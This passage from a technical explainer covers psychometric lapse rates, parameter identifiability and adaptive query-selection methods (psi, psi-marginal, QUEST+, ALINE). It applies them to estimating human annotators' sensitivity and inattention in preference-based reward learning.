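So 28 easy queries are worth more for this purpose than a million hard ones. (This assumes that the learner knows the gaps and has only these two candidates in mind. A real learner has to consider every combination of β and ℓ, which makes the hard queries even less useful.)

### Does a free lapse rate remove the bias?

Psychophysicists have argued about the practical consequences. As the previous section described, Wichmann and Hill found that estimates were severely biased when the lapse shortfall, λ, was fixed at zero, but "essentially unbiased" when λ was free and there were at least 480 trials. They also say that λ needs a tight constraint because it covaries with the other two parameters, and warn that a fit can return a misleadingly large λ when the observer performs well but the experiment has no trials at high performance levels.

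Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function*, repeated the simulations and confirmed the first result but not the second. Freeing λ in the recommended way left significant, systematic bias in both threshold and slope. In a later summary, *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins adds that the bias was worst when an adaptive method chose the stimuli. Wichmann and Hill had simulated only fixed sets of stimuli, which may account for part of the disagreement. An adaptive method that targets the threshold and slope, and assumes a lapse rate, gains little from very easy stimuli. Freeing λ afterwards can then leave the bias in place or make it worse.

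Because the parameters trade off, leaving one free can bias the estimates as well as make them uncertain. If the data contain almost no information about λ, chance determines where its estimate falls within the allowed range, and the slope estimate changes with it. For an observer who never lapses, λ can only be overestimated, so the slope comes out too steep on average. For an observer whose true λ is near Wichmann and Hill's upper limit of 0.06, most errors are underestimates of λ, which make the slope too shallow. This explanation is consistent with the overestimated slopes that Wichmann and Hill got with only 120 trials.

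Their claim therefore seems too strong as a general one about free lapse rates. There is still reason to include λ in the model, since both sides found that assuming zero lapses causes bias. But a free λ only helps reliably if the experiment includes trials that help estimate it.

### 3,000 trials without an easy one

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a tutorial for Prins and Frederick Kingdom's Palamedes Toolbox, demonstrates the problem on simulated data. The observer has a location (threshold) of 0, a slope of 1 and a λ of exactly 0. The experiment has 600 trials at each of five stimulus strengths from −1 to 1. With two options per trial, true accuracy runs from 63% at the weakest stimulus to 87% at the strongest, so accuracy never comes near its ceiling.

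The tutorial fits the data with λ free and gives it a beta prior with parameters 1 and 10, which puts 95% of its probability on values of λ below about 0.26. After 3,000 trials, the posterior for λ is only mildly narrower than this prior. It peaks at λ = 0.0996, which corresponds to an observer who guesses on a fifth of trials. The most probable values of the location and slope are −0.365 and 1.18.

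Maximum-likelihood fits to the published counts show why the trials are so uninformative. With λ fixed at 0, the best location is 0.03 and the best slope 1.02, very close to the truth. With λ fixed at 0.1, they are −0.40 and 1.50. Within the range of the experiment, the two curves are almost the same:

| Stimulus | Observed accuracy | Best fit, λ = 0 | Best fit, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 61.5% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
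| −0.5 | 68.5% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| 0 | 75.5% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 80.9% | 81.7% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 86.5% | 85.6% |
| 4 | not tested | 99.2% | 89.9% |

The counts are about three times as probable under the wrong curve, with λ = 0.1, as under the right one, a difference that chance variation is enough to produce. At a stimulus of 4, the right curve predicts fewer than one error in 50 trials and the wrong curve predicts five, so moving even 50 of the 3,000 trials there would have mostly settled which curve was right.

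By default, Palamedes draws its best-fitting curve from the most probable value of each parameter taken separately. In this example, that curve visibly misses the data, giving 79.4% at a stimulus of 0.5, for instance, where the observed accuracy was 82.3%. The three values are plausible individually but not in combination, because a high λ requires a steep slope and a low location. Finding the peak of the full three-way posterior instead gives λ = 0.066, a location of −0.292 and a slope of 1.272. The resulting curve fits well, but all three parameter estimates are still wrong. Palamedes Toolbox recommends treating a visible mismatch like the first curve's as a sign of a serious problem with the data.

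If the annotator has no bias towards the left or right option, the choice curve must pass through 50% at a gap of zero, so a preference learner, unlike this experimenter, doesn't have to estimate the curve's location. There is still a trade-off between β and ℓ, as the previous table shows.

### If sensitivity can differ for every query

So far β has been a constant for each annotator. Xing models the log-odds of choosing A as η + βΔ, where both β and η can vary from query to query. Here β reflects how much attention the annotator gives to the difference between the options, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the option shown first. A query can have a low β because the important difference is hard to notice.

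Suppose first that η is zero and that a single query has an unknown gap and an unknown β. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer pins down the unknowns near their true values, follows in a few steps. Write s = βΔ for the log-odds and q = σ(s) for the probability of choosing A. One answer carries information q(1 − q) about s. A small increase in Δ raises s by β times as much, and a small increase in β raises it by Δ times as much. By the chain rule, the information matrix for (Δ, β) is q(1 − q) times the matrix

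| | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | β² | βΔ |
| **β** | βΔ | Δ² |

The determinant of this matrix is β²Δ² − (βΔ)² = 0. The matrix has rank one, so the answer is informative only about the product βΔ. If the gap grows by 1% and β shrinks by 1%, the probabilities stay the same to first order. Repeating the query a thousand times multiplies every entry by a thousand, but the determinant is still zero. If η is also unknown, there are three unknowns and the matrix still has rank one.

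Xing then proves a result about whole data sets, in which the learner knows the choice probability for every pair exactly:

- If defaults can vary freely, *any* reward function fits, with any non-negative sensitivities. The defaults make up the difference.
- If all the defaults are zero, a reward function fits whenever it ranks the two options in each compared pair the way the majority does, and gives equal rewards to options that split the answers evenly. The sensitivity for each pair is then the observed log-odds divided by the gap.

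For example, suppose annotators prefer A to B with log-odds of 1 (73%), B to C with log-odds of 2 (88%) and A to C with log-odds of 3 (95%). Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit these preferences if the sensitivity β is 1 for every pair. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well if β is 1/9 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. The gap in reward between A and B is half the gap between B and C in the first case, and nine times that gap in the second. A developer who needs to know how much of one quality to trade for another can't work it out from these data without an assumption about β.

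The lapse rate is also unidentifiable if sensitivity can vary freely between queries. An annotator with a constant β and ℓ = 0.1 has smaller apparent log-odds on easy queries than the reward gaps would imply. A model without lapses can reproduce these log-odds by using a lower β for each easy query.

Assuming a constant β when it varies can make the fitted rewards rank items in the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the majority is right about every pair, but annotators are much more sensitive to the difference between B and C than to the others. With log-odds of 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2 for B over C, and equal numbers of answers for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. It therefore ranks B above A, although annotators chose A in 60% of the answers on that pair.

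### What a constant β makes possible

The rank-one result applies to a query with its own unknown gap and its own unknown β. A learner can still estimate one β across several known gaps. Each answer then gives information about a combination of β and ℓ that depends on the gap. An answer at a small gap is informative about (1 − ℓ)β, and an answer at a very large gap is informative about ℓ. Each answer's information matrix still has rank one, but the sum of matrices for different combinations has full rank.

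An appendix to Xing's paper fits β, without a lapse term, to data in which the gaps are known. The data come from an experiment by other researchers, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target orientation. The experimenters set the angles, so the gaps had the same known values for everyone. The fitted slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Because everyone's slope is in the same units, this sixfold range is a real difference between people, although it could reflect eyesight as much as attention.

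The reward gaps between chatbot replies are not known in advance, but the learner can instead use the fact that gaps in overlapping comparisons must add up. The gap between replies A and C, for example, must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. With m replies and constant β and ℓ, the learner has m unknowns, which are the m − 1 scaled gaps and the lapse rate. Comparing every pair gives m(m − 1)/2 choice probabilities, which is enough when m is at least 3.

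The simplest case has three evenly spaced replies. Let p₁ be the share of answers favouring the better reply when the two are neighbours, and p₂ the share for the best against the worst. Let R = (p₂ − 1/2)/(p₁ − 1/2) and t = √(2/R − 1). The lapse model then gives

1 − ℓ = 2(p₁ − 1/2)/t.

With p₁ = 90.7% and p₂ = 94.8%, this yields ℓ = 0.10. No one has told the learner what the gaps are.

This only works well if some of the comparisons are easy. If sampling error raises p₂ by one percentage point in this example, the estimate of ℓ falls from 0.10 to 0.08. If an annotator with the same lapse rate compared much closer replies, the true shares might be 61.0% and 70.8%. The same one-point error would then move the estimate from 0.10 to −1.07, which is impossible because a lapse rate can't be negative.

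Additivity also provides a test of the model. Xing proves that a single set of Bradley–Terry rewards can reproduce the observed log-odds if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. A nonzero sum means that something in the standard model is wrong, but the cause could be either varying sensitivity or lapses, since even a constant lapse rate produces nonzero sums.

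Real annotators presumably fall between having one constant β and having a separate β for every query. A developer could, for example, use one β for coding queries and another for medical ones. This works as long as each β covers several queries whose gaps are known or tied together.

If sensitivity might vary more finely than that, the learner needs a different kind of evidence, and Xing suggests response times. In the experiment with tilted bars, a choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, ignoring its direction, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. This is a reason to record response times, but it doesn't show that they would solve the problem, because even 0.035 bits per answer is very little and the task involved perception, not preference.

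### Easy queries and informative priors

The most direct way to separate β from ℓ is to include easy queries, which Palamedes Toolbox calls free trials. They narrow the range for ℓ, which also narrows the range for everything that trades off against ℓ.

The table gives the standard errors that Fisher information predicts for an annotator with β = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 after 300 queries with known gaps.

| Queries and prior | Standard error of β | Standard error of ℓ |
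|---|---|---|
| 150 at a gap of 0.5, 150 at 1, no prior | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| The same queries, prior on ℓ with standard deviation 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 150 at a gap of 1, 150 at 6, no prior | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The first design can't usefully estimate either quantity. One of them must lie between 0 and 1, but its standard error is 2.9, so the answers provide almost no information about it. Replacing the hardest queries with easy ones makes both estimates usable.

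Palamedes Toolbox's *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function* uses an example data set of 240 trials, which constrains the lapse rate λ much more tightly than the 3,000 trials in the problematic example. Stimulus strength is 6.9 in 65 of the 240 trials and below 3 in the rest. The observer got all 65 right. If errors at a strength of 6.9 could come only from lapses, those 65 correct answers alone rule out a λ above 4.5% at the 95% confidence level.

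*Toward a more accurate estimation of perceptual learning magnitude*, a study of how people improve at a visual task, combined easy catch trials with the model from Prins (2012). In initial simulations, conventional fits could significantly overestimate performance when lapse rates were fairly high.

The difficulty for preferences is being sure that a query is easy, because the learner has only an estimate of the gap.

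An informative prior on the lapse rate ℓ reduces the standard error of the sensitivity β from 3.7 to 0.19 (second row of the table) by ruling out extreme lapse rates, which makes the estimate of β usable. But the standard error of ℓ stays at 0.05, the value set by the prior, so the learner has learned nothing about how often this annotator lapses. If the prior is centred on 0.1 and the true rate is 0.2, the estimate of β will be about 11% too low.

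That may be acceptable when ℓ is a nuisance parameter. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, go further and fix the lapse rate λ at 0.02, which amounts to a prior with no width. They say this value is certainly not exactly right, but that an experiment like their example, with 50 trials at each of five stimuli, generally contains too little information to estimate λ. Palamedes Toolbox recommends always using a prior and adapting it to the population, with different ones for young children, experienced observers and undergraduates taking part for course credit. Someone hiring annotators could similarly base a prior on the lapse rates of past workers on the same platform.

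A prior cannot solve the problem of free sensitivities in the same way. Where the likelihood is completely flat, the posterior matches the prior no matter how much data is collected, so the learned trade-offs between rewards would be the developer's assumptions.

### Sharing lapse rates across tasks and people

Another approach is to fit a single ℓ to each person's answers across several conditions. Palamedes does this by default, while letting thresholds and slopes differ between conditions, because lapses by definition do not depend on the stimulus. Its tutorials cite a 2023 paper by Prins in *Behavior Research Methods* for the finding that this makes the lapse estimate more accurate and precise. For annotators, the conditions might be types of query. Easy coding queries would then help to separate β from ℓ on medical queries, even if none of the medical queries are easy. A single ℓ would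 be wrong for someone who reads code carefully but skims long medical answers. Sharing ℓ also helps little if no condition has easy queries.

Comparisons between conditions seem less fragile than the estimates themselves. Prins reports that tests for such differences are very robust to fixing the lapse rate at a wrong value. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements*, a study of how people judge distance travelled, refitted its data with a separate lapse rate for each participant. The estimates of discrimination shifted slightly, but the relative differences between conditions did not change. Neither result covers comparisons between two annotators who lapse at different rates, where ignoring lapses is most likely to mislead.

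Hierarchical models assume that annotators' individual lapse rates come from a common distribution, and estimate its mean and spread from everyone's answers. This pulls each annotator's estimate towards the group mean, most strongly where their own answers are least informative. Palamedes fits such a model whenever the data include several observers, again citing Prins's 2023 paper.

The best available test of how well hierarchical models recover lapse rates comes from research on heartbeat perception. In *Hierarchical Bayesian modeling of interoceptive psychophysics*, Courtin, Ehmsen and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 people with 80 trials each and fitted hierarchical models to the data. The estimated group means for threshold and slope closely matched the true values. The estimated mean lapse rate often did not, though its 90% credible interval was usually wide enough to contain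 the true value. Individual lapse rates were also more uncertain than individual thresholds and slopes. Courtin and colleagues treat lapse rates as nuisance parameters, so this imprecision did not matter for their purposes.

Having more participants does help estimate the group-level parameters. Courtin and colleagues also fitted their model to real data from 513 participants, with one lapse rate per person across two conditions. In that fit, the data dominated the priors for all the group-level parameters, including the mean and spread of the lapse rates. A large annotation project could probably learn its workforce's typical lapse rate this way, and that rate would make a good informative prior for each new annotator.

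Pooling is less suited to finding annotators who differ from their group. Suppose the average λ in a group is 0.05, and the group distribution carries as much weight as 40 easy queries. If an annotator gets 2 of 10 easy queries wrong, the observed error rate is 20%, but the pooled estimate of λ is only 0.08. With 20 errors in 100 easy queries, the estimate rises to about 0.16. Staying close to the group average is sensible after 10 queries, since two errors could be bad luck, but it also makes a careless annotator who sees few easy queries look much like everyone else.

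## How do adaptive procedures in psychophysics choose the next trial?

Easy queries help to estimate the lapse rate, ℓ, but each one takes the place of a harder comparison. An experimenter who fixes the schedule in advance has to guess the right mixture of easy and hard queries. An adaptive procedure uses the answers so far to choose each trial, and the more sophisticated ones calculate how much each possible trial is expected to reduce uncertainty. The worked examples below use the choice model from the earlier sections and assume that the reward gaps are known, as stimulus strengths are in psychophysics.

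### From staircases to QUEST

The classical alternative is the method of constant stimuli, in which the experimenter picks a few stimulus strengths beforehand and presents each many times. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, objects that this method wastes trials on stimuli far from the threshold, where answers give little information about the threshold. Shen (2014) adds that it is especially slow when slopes are shallow or lapse rates high, and that the chosen strengths may prove unsuitable.

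A staircase is a simple adaptive procedure. In one common version, the stimulus gets weaker after two correct answers in a row and stronger after every wrong one. It settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is 0.5, which corresponds to an accuracy of √0.5, or 70.7%. The procedure assumes nothing about the psychometric function except that accuracy rises with stimulus strength. But lapses also lower accuracy, so they raise the stimulus strength at which the staircase settles. Without lapses, an annotator reaches 70.7% at a reward gap of 0.88/β. With ℓ = 0.1, the gap is 1.00/β, and estimating β from the staircase without accounting for lapses would give a value about 11% too low.

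QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, chooses each trial using a model and all the previous answers. The experimenter fixes the model's slope, guess rate and lapse rate in advance, and the procedure maintains a probability distribution over the one remaining unknown, the threshold. It places the next trial at the most probable threshold, while a later variant, ZEST, uses the mean of the distribution. Neither can detect an error in the assumed slope or lapse rate. Treutwein remarks that experimenters can sometimes estimate the lapse rate from the data afterwards, but usually have to specify it beforehand.

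### The psi method

In 1999 Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler introduced the psi method, which estimates the threshold and the slope together. It doesn't aim trials at the current best guess. It compares all the available stimuli by how uncertain the experimenter should expect to be after each one. *A reliable and efficient adaptive Bayesian method to assess static lower limb position sense*, which applied psi to people's sense of where their legs are, sets out the calculation:

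1. Make a grid of parameter values and give each combination θ a prior probability p(θ).
2. For each candidate stimulus x, predict the answer r. Each combination implies a probability P(r | x, θ), and the average over the grid is P(r | x) = Σ p(θ)P(r | x, θ).
3. Work out the posterior that would follow each possible answer, p(θ | x, r) = p(θ)P(r | x, θ)/P(r | x).
4. Measure the uncertainty in each of those posteriors by its entropy, H(x, r) = −Σ p(θ | x, r) log₂ p(θ | x, r). The unit is the bit. Two equally probable combinations have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0.
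5. Average the entropies over the possible answers, weighting each by P(r | x).
6. Present the stimulus with the lowest expected entropy, record the answer, and use the matching posterior as p(θ) for the next trial.

The *information gain* of a stimulus is the current entropy minus the expected entropy from step 5, so step 6 picks the stimulus with the largest information gain.

A typical grid is small enough for a computer to search between trials. The simulations in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* used 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, or 948 combinations. With 79 candidate stimuli and two possible answers, psi calculates about 150,000 posterior probabilities before each trial. When the run ends, the posterior mean is the estimate.

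Bak and Pillow (2018), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, use an equivalent formula that makes it easier to see which trials are informative. They write the information gain as the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy of the answer when θ is known. The first term is large when the answer is hard to predict. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the parameters were known. The answer to a query between two equally good options is highly unpredictable, but the query gives no information about β and ℓ because every combination of them predicts 50%. A query is informative when the candidate combinations make different predictions.

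The original Psi still holds the lapse rate fixed. The simulations with 948 combinations set it to zero. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* assumes random answers on 2% of trials, which puts the ceiling of the curve at 99%.

### Two explanations for 88% accuracy

The same calculation can distinguish noise from lapses if the grid includes values of ℓ. Suppose only two equally probable candidates remain. Either the annotator has β = 1 and never lapses, or has β = 1.85 and lapses on a fifth of queries. The table gives the chance of picking the better option under each candidate, and the information gain.

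| Reward gap Δ | β = 1, ℓ = 0 | β = 1.85, ℓ = 0.2 | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 67.3% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 79.1% | 0.004 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 0.000 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 90.0% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.045 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 0.052 |

At a gap of 2, both candidates predict 88%, so no number of answers there could separate them. At a gap of 6, their predictions are almost ten percentage points apart. The annotator will probably get this query right (94.9%, averaging over the candidates), but a right answer raises the first candidate's probability only from 50% to 52.6% and leaves 0.998 bits of entropy. A wrong answer has a probability of 5.1%, and it lowers the first candidate's probability to 2.4% and the entropy to 0.164 bits. The expected entropy is therefore 0.949 × 0.998 + 0.051 × 0.164, or about 0.955 bits, which is 0.045 bits less than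 the initial 1 bit.

An easy query is thus useful mainly because it may produce a mistake, which is rare but very informative. If the annotator lapses on a fifth of queries, about 11 queries at a gap of 6 will on average favour the second candidate by 20 to 1. If the annotator never lapses, it takes about 32 queries to favour the first candidate as strongly, because a run of correct answers is weaker evidence than a single mistake.

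### QUEST+ and updated maximum likelihood

Both of these procedures can include the lapse rate among the unknowns. Andrew Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) generalises the psi calculation to any number of stimulus dimensions, parameters and possible answers, so a preference task could, for example, allow "about equal" as a third answer. QUEST+ places trials differently from QUEST. According to OPI, a software interface for visual-field tests that includes a version of QUEST+, it optimises its steps using entropy rather than the mean or mode of the current distribution.

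This generality requires a large grid. With 20 values per parameter, four parameters give 160,000 combinations and eight give more than 25 billion. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* describes QUEST+ as scaling poorly beyond four dimensions, and proposes a particle filter, which tracks a sample of plausible combinations instead of the full grid. Its model includes lapses. A reward model has far more than four unknowns, so a preference learner would need a similar approximation.

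After each answer, the updated maximum-likelihood procedure re-estimates the threshold, slope and lapse rate. It then finds the "sweet points" of the estimated curve, which are the stimulus strengths where another answer would most reduce the variance of one of the estimates. The sweet points for threshold and slope lie on the rising part of the curve, and the one for the lapse rate is the strongest stimulus available. A staircase rule moves between these points, towards stronger stimuli after a wrong answer and towards weaker ones after a run of right answers. Repeated errors therefore lead to easy trials, which can show whether lapses caused the errors. The procedure avoids searching over every possible stimulus and answer, but it chooses among the sweet points based on the last few answers rather than an estimate of which parameter most needs more data.

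### Psi-marginal: testing for lapses only when it helps

An adaptive procedure can waste trials on a precise estimate of the lapse rate when the experimenter wants only the threshold and slope. But fixing the lapse rate causes bias when the fixed value is wrong. Prins (2013) describes a compromise, the psi-marginal method, which keeps the lapse rate in the posterior but chooses trials to reduce uncertainty about the threshold and slope alone.

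This requires one additional operation between steps 3 and 4. For an annotator whose sensitivity is the target and whose lapse rate is a nuisance, the procedure sums each possible posterior over ℓ,

p(β | x, r) = Σ p(β, ℓ | x, r), summing over ℓ,

and computes the entropy of the result. It still carries the full posterior for β and ℓ forward to the next trial, so it doesn't lose track of how the two trade off.

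The table below shows the effect for a grid of four equally probable combinations, with β at 1 or 1.85 and ℓ at 0 or 0.2. All figures are information gains in bits. The second column is for the original psi method, which assumes ℓ = 0, the third is for a method that targets both parameters, and the fourth is for psi-marginal. The last column is for psi-marginal when only the two candidates from the previous example remain.

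| Reward gap Δ | ℓ fixed at 0, target β | Target β and ℓ | Target β, ℓ a nuisance | Target β, two candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.045 |

Given four candidate queries, the method that targets both parameters chooses the easy one, which has a gap of 6. Psi-marginal chooses a gap of 1. It gives the easy query almost no value because an error there is evidence for lapses but, at this stage, provides hardly any information about β.

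Suppose, however, that the annotator has already answered many queries at a gap of 2 and got 88% of them right. This rules out the combinations that predict 80% (β = 1 with lapses) and 98% (β = 1.85 without), leaving β = 1 without lapses and β = 1.85 with them. Learning ℓ now also determines β, so psi-marginal chooses the easy query. Because the procedure itself chooses when to ask these easy queries, which serve as attention checks, the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance how many to include.

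The same software can reproduce the older methods. According to the Palamedes Toolbox's *Questions and answers*, treating the threshold and slope as the parameters of primary interest and fixing the other two gives the original psi method, and fixing everything except the threshold gives more or less QUEST. An experimenter can also treat both the slope and the lapse rate as nuisances, which in Prins's simulations changed the stimulus levels tested and made the threshold estimate more precise and the slope estimate less precise. A buyer of annotations who wants to know the lapse rate should therefore make it a parameter of primary interest. With ℓ as a nuisance, psi-marginal stops testing for lapses as soon as they no longer matter for estimating β, which may be long before its estimate of ℓ is good enough to judge the annotator.

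### Why data from the original psi method should not be refitted

Palamedes Toolbox still uses the original psi method by default, but it strongly advises against collecting data with that method and then refitting with a free lapse rate. This advice seems to conflict with a more general claim in Treutwein's review, which divides an adaptive procedure into placing the trials, deciding when to stop and making the final estimate, and says that experimenters can in principle exchange these parts between procedures without any loss.

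The second column of the table shows why. If a method assumes ℓ = 0, a query at a gap of 6 is almost uninformative, because an attentive annotator should get it right under either value of β. The method therefore chooses a gap of 2, where the two values give clearly different predictions. Suppose the annotator has β = 1.85 and ℓ = 0.2 and gets 88 of 100 such queries right. Assuming no lapses, the odds favour β = 1 over β = 1.85 by about 25,000 to 1. Refitting with ℓ free recovers the correct explanation, but β = 1 with ℓ = 0 fits equally well, and the method never ran the queries at a gap of 6 that could have distinguished the two.

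With a full range of values for ℓ, a family of curves fits about equally well, as in the earlier example with 3,000 trials. Palamedes Toolbox points out that the data can still give a quite precise estimate of the stimulus strength at which *overall* accuracy reaches, say, 75%. But they don't determine how much of the shortfall in accuracy is due to perception and how much to lapses. Someone who already has such data could run more easy trials. If that isn't possible, refitting with several plausible fixed lapse rates would at least show how much the conclusions depend on the assumed lapse rate.

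### What happens when the model leaves lapses out

Bak and Pillow tested what happens when an algorithm chooses trials using the wrong model. Their simulated observers saw a stimulus from a 21 × 21 grid and reported which of four directions it was moving in. On each trial, the adaptive algorithms presented the stimulus with the largest information gain, while a baseline picked stimuli uniformly at random. They ran each algorithm with and without lapses in its model and averaged each result over 100 runs. They measured error as the mean squared difference between the true and estimated choice probabilities across the whole grid.

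When the observer never lapsed, adaptive selection needed 50–60 trials to become as accurate as random selection was after 100, and including lapses in the model made it only slightly worse. When the observer guessed on 20% of trials (ℓ = 0.2, which with four options means 15% errors on the easiest stimuli), adaptive selection did worse than random selection if the model left out lapses, but was again much faster if the model included them. The best version estimated the posterior by sampling, and it chose some easy trials without being programmed to.

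Bak and Pillow report that posterior entropy fell faster with adaptive selection than with random selection in all of these conditions, even when the model ignored lapses and the estimates were worse. A developer therefore can't rely on falling uncertainty to show that active querying is working, because the uncertainty is calculated from the same wrong model.

The damage depends on the lapse rate. At rates up to about 0.05, which Bak and Pillow consider typical of well-designed experiments with people, adaptive selection still tended to beat random selection even when the model ignored lapses. They also reordered more than 10,000 real answers from monkeys doing a similar task, and found that adaptive ordering would have reached a given accuracy sooner. Models with and without lapses performed about equally well on this data because the monkeys almost never lapsed. Paid annotators could plausibly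 fall anywhere between the two simulated extremes, and including lapses seems the safer choice because it reduces performance very little when there are none.

### Aiming at the wrong parameters

Including the lapse rate in the model is not always enough to estimate it well. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on a simulated psychometric function with an unknown threshold, slope, guess rate and lapse rate. QUEST+ targeted all four parameters at once. Psi-marginal and the paper's own method, a neural network also called ALINE, targeted either the threshold and slope or the guess and lapse rates.

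All three methods estimated the threshold and slope about equally well, but QUEST+ had clearly larger errors than the other two on the guess and lapse rates. Huang and colleagues explain that the threshold and slope are easier to learn, so they dominate the choice of trials when all four parameters count equally. When ALINE targeted the threshold and slope, it concentrated its trials near the estimated threshold. When it targeted the guess and lapse rates, it chose extreme stimuli, where an error is more likely to be random than due to limited discrimination.

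In the four-candidate example, the method with both targets chose the easy query because the starting uncertainty was different. That example has only two values for each parameter, and the two lapse rates are far apart. On a realistic grid, there is usually more to learn about the threshold and slope at first, and a total measured in bits counts a bit about the slope the same as a bit about lapses. It is therefore better to name the quantity of interest, since targeting "everything" makes the balance depend on the grid and the priors.

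### How precise are the estimates after 60 to 120 trials?

In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated a test of stereo vision with 60, 90 or 120 trials. They compared constant stimuli, ZEST, psi, psi-marginal and two variants that refine the grid during the run. For observers whose accuracy rose steadily with stimulus strength, every adaptive method had a median bias below 1%, compared with more than 3.5% for constant stimuli. With 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as constant stimuli and 1.6 times as precise as psi. With 60 trials, it was about as precise as psi with 120.

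They also simulated people who answered entirely at random. A method missed such a person if it returned a measurable threshold instead of one in the range that counts as stereoblind. All the methods did well when they assumed that accuracy never falls as the stimulus gets stronger, with miss rates below 1.1%. The differences appeared when the fitted curve was also allowed to fall at high strengths, as it does for some people in stereo vision:

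| Method | Share of random responders missed |
|---|---|
| Constant stimuli | 56–63% |
| Psi, and psi with a refined grid | 21–33% |
| ZEST, psi-marginal, and psi-marginal with a refined grid | about 4% at 60 trials, 1% at 90 and 0.15% at 120 |

A more flexible curve can thus make random answers look like a real ability, and the way a method chooses its trials affects how often this happens. But when observers' accuracy did fall at high strengths, every method that assumed the simpler curve, which rules out such a fall, had a median bias above 4,000%. Constant stimuli did as badly as the adaptive methods, so the bias came from the model, not from adaptive selection.

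These results are weak evidence about partial inattention. The simulated lapse shortfall, λ, ranged only from 0.5% to 3.5%, and the methods didn't estimate it; the method of constant stimuli, for example, fixed it at 1.75%. The advantage of psi-marginal must therefore have come from treating the slope, rather than λ, as a nuisance parameter. Someone who guesses on every trial is also much easier to detect than someone who guesses on one trial in five.

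There is evidence that estimating fewer parameters can work even better for some purposes. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, found that ZEST with a well-chosen fixed slope generally estimated thresholds with less bias and more precision than versions of psi and psi-marginal. Chopin and colleagues also gave ZEST a slope they considered optimal, but found that psi-marginal performed better. The two studies used different conditions, so they don't establish which method is better in general. Both concern thresholds, however, and a method that fixes the slope can't measure an annotator's sensitivity if sensitivity is the slope, as it is in the choice model.

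### Training the selection rule in advance

All of the methods described so far do their calculations during the experiment, and psi and its descendants usually consider only the next trial. They can therefore miss pairs of trials that are useful together but not separately, although Chopin and colleagues considered only one step in their version of psi because looking two steps ahead is no better.

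*Amortized* design does most of the computation before the experiment. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network on many simulated experiments, rewarding it for choosing trials that lead to accurate estimates over the whole run. During the real experiment, the network takes in the answers so far and immediately outputs the next trial. ALINE works this way and also outputs the parameter estimates. On the psychometric task, it was about ten times as fast as QUEST+ and psi-marginal, and its accuracy was similar to that of psi-marginal when both had the same target. The user can change the target without retraining the network, but changing the prior requires retraining.

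*Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that limitation by extending ALINE so that the network can also take in a prior chosen by the user, or data from earlier participants. The method, IMBUE, includes a filter that gives each piece of outside information a reliability score between 0 and 1 and drops it if the score is 0.5 or lower. The scores depend on how well the information agrees with the current participant's answers, so the filter excludes everything until the first answer arrives, and what it excludes may change later.

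Zhao and colleagues trained the filter on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant examples. The earlier participant's parameters were close to the current participant's in 70% of cases and unrelated in the other 30%. On four benchmarks, reliable outside information made the early trials more informative, and unreliable information did little harm compared with having none. Without this training, giving the network outside information could worsen performance even when the information was reliable. Most of the robustness came from training on the mixture, and the filter reduced the harm further.

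For annotation, this suggests starting each new annotator with a prior on sensitivity and lapse rate estimated from earlier annotators' answers, while allowing for someone unusual. But if the first few queries are all hard, the filter would get little evidence against a prior that is wrong about lapses. Training in simulation also carries the simulator's assumptions into every later experiment. Huang and colleagues warn that ALINE may perform worse when real observations differ substantially from its training data. If a network were trained only on simulated annotators who never lapse, nothing in its training would have taught it to ask easy queries.

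## Which comparisons should a preference learner ask for?

The best query for an active reward learner depends on whether it is estimating the reward gap Δ, the sensitivity β or the lapse rate ℓ.

### The best gap for each unknown

If P is the probability of choosing option A, one answer carries Fisher information

(∂P/∂θ)² / (P(1 − P))

about an unknown θ. The numerator depends on how strongly the probability responds to θ, and the denominator is the variance of the answer. With s = σ(βΔ), the choice model is P = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ)s, and its derivatives are

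- ∂P/∂Δ = (1 − ℓ)β s(1 − s)
- ∂P/∂β = (1 − ℓ)Δ s(1 − s)
- ∂P/∂ℓ = 1/2 − s.

The derivative for Δ is largest at a tie. The derivative for β is zero at a tie, because the predicted probability is 50% for every β. It rises as the gap widens, then falls at large gaps, where an attentive annotator picks the better option at almost any β. The derivative for ℓ keeps growing in size as the gap widens.

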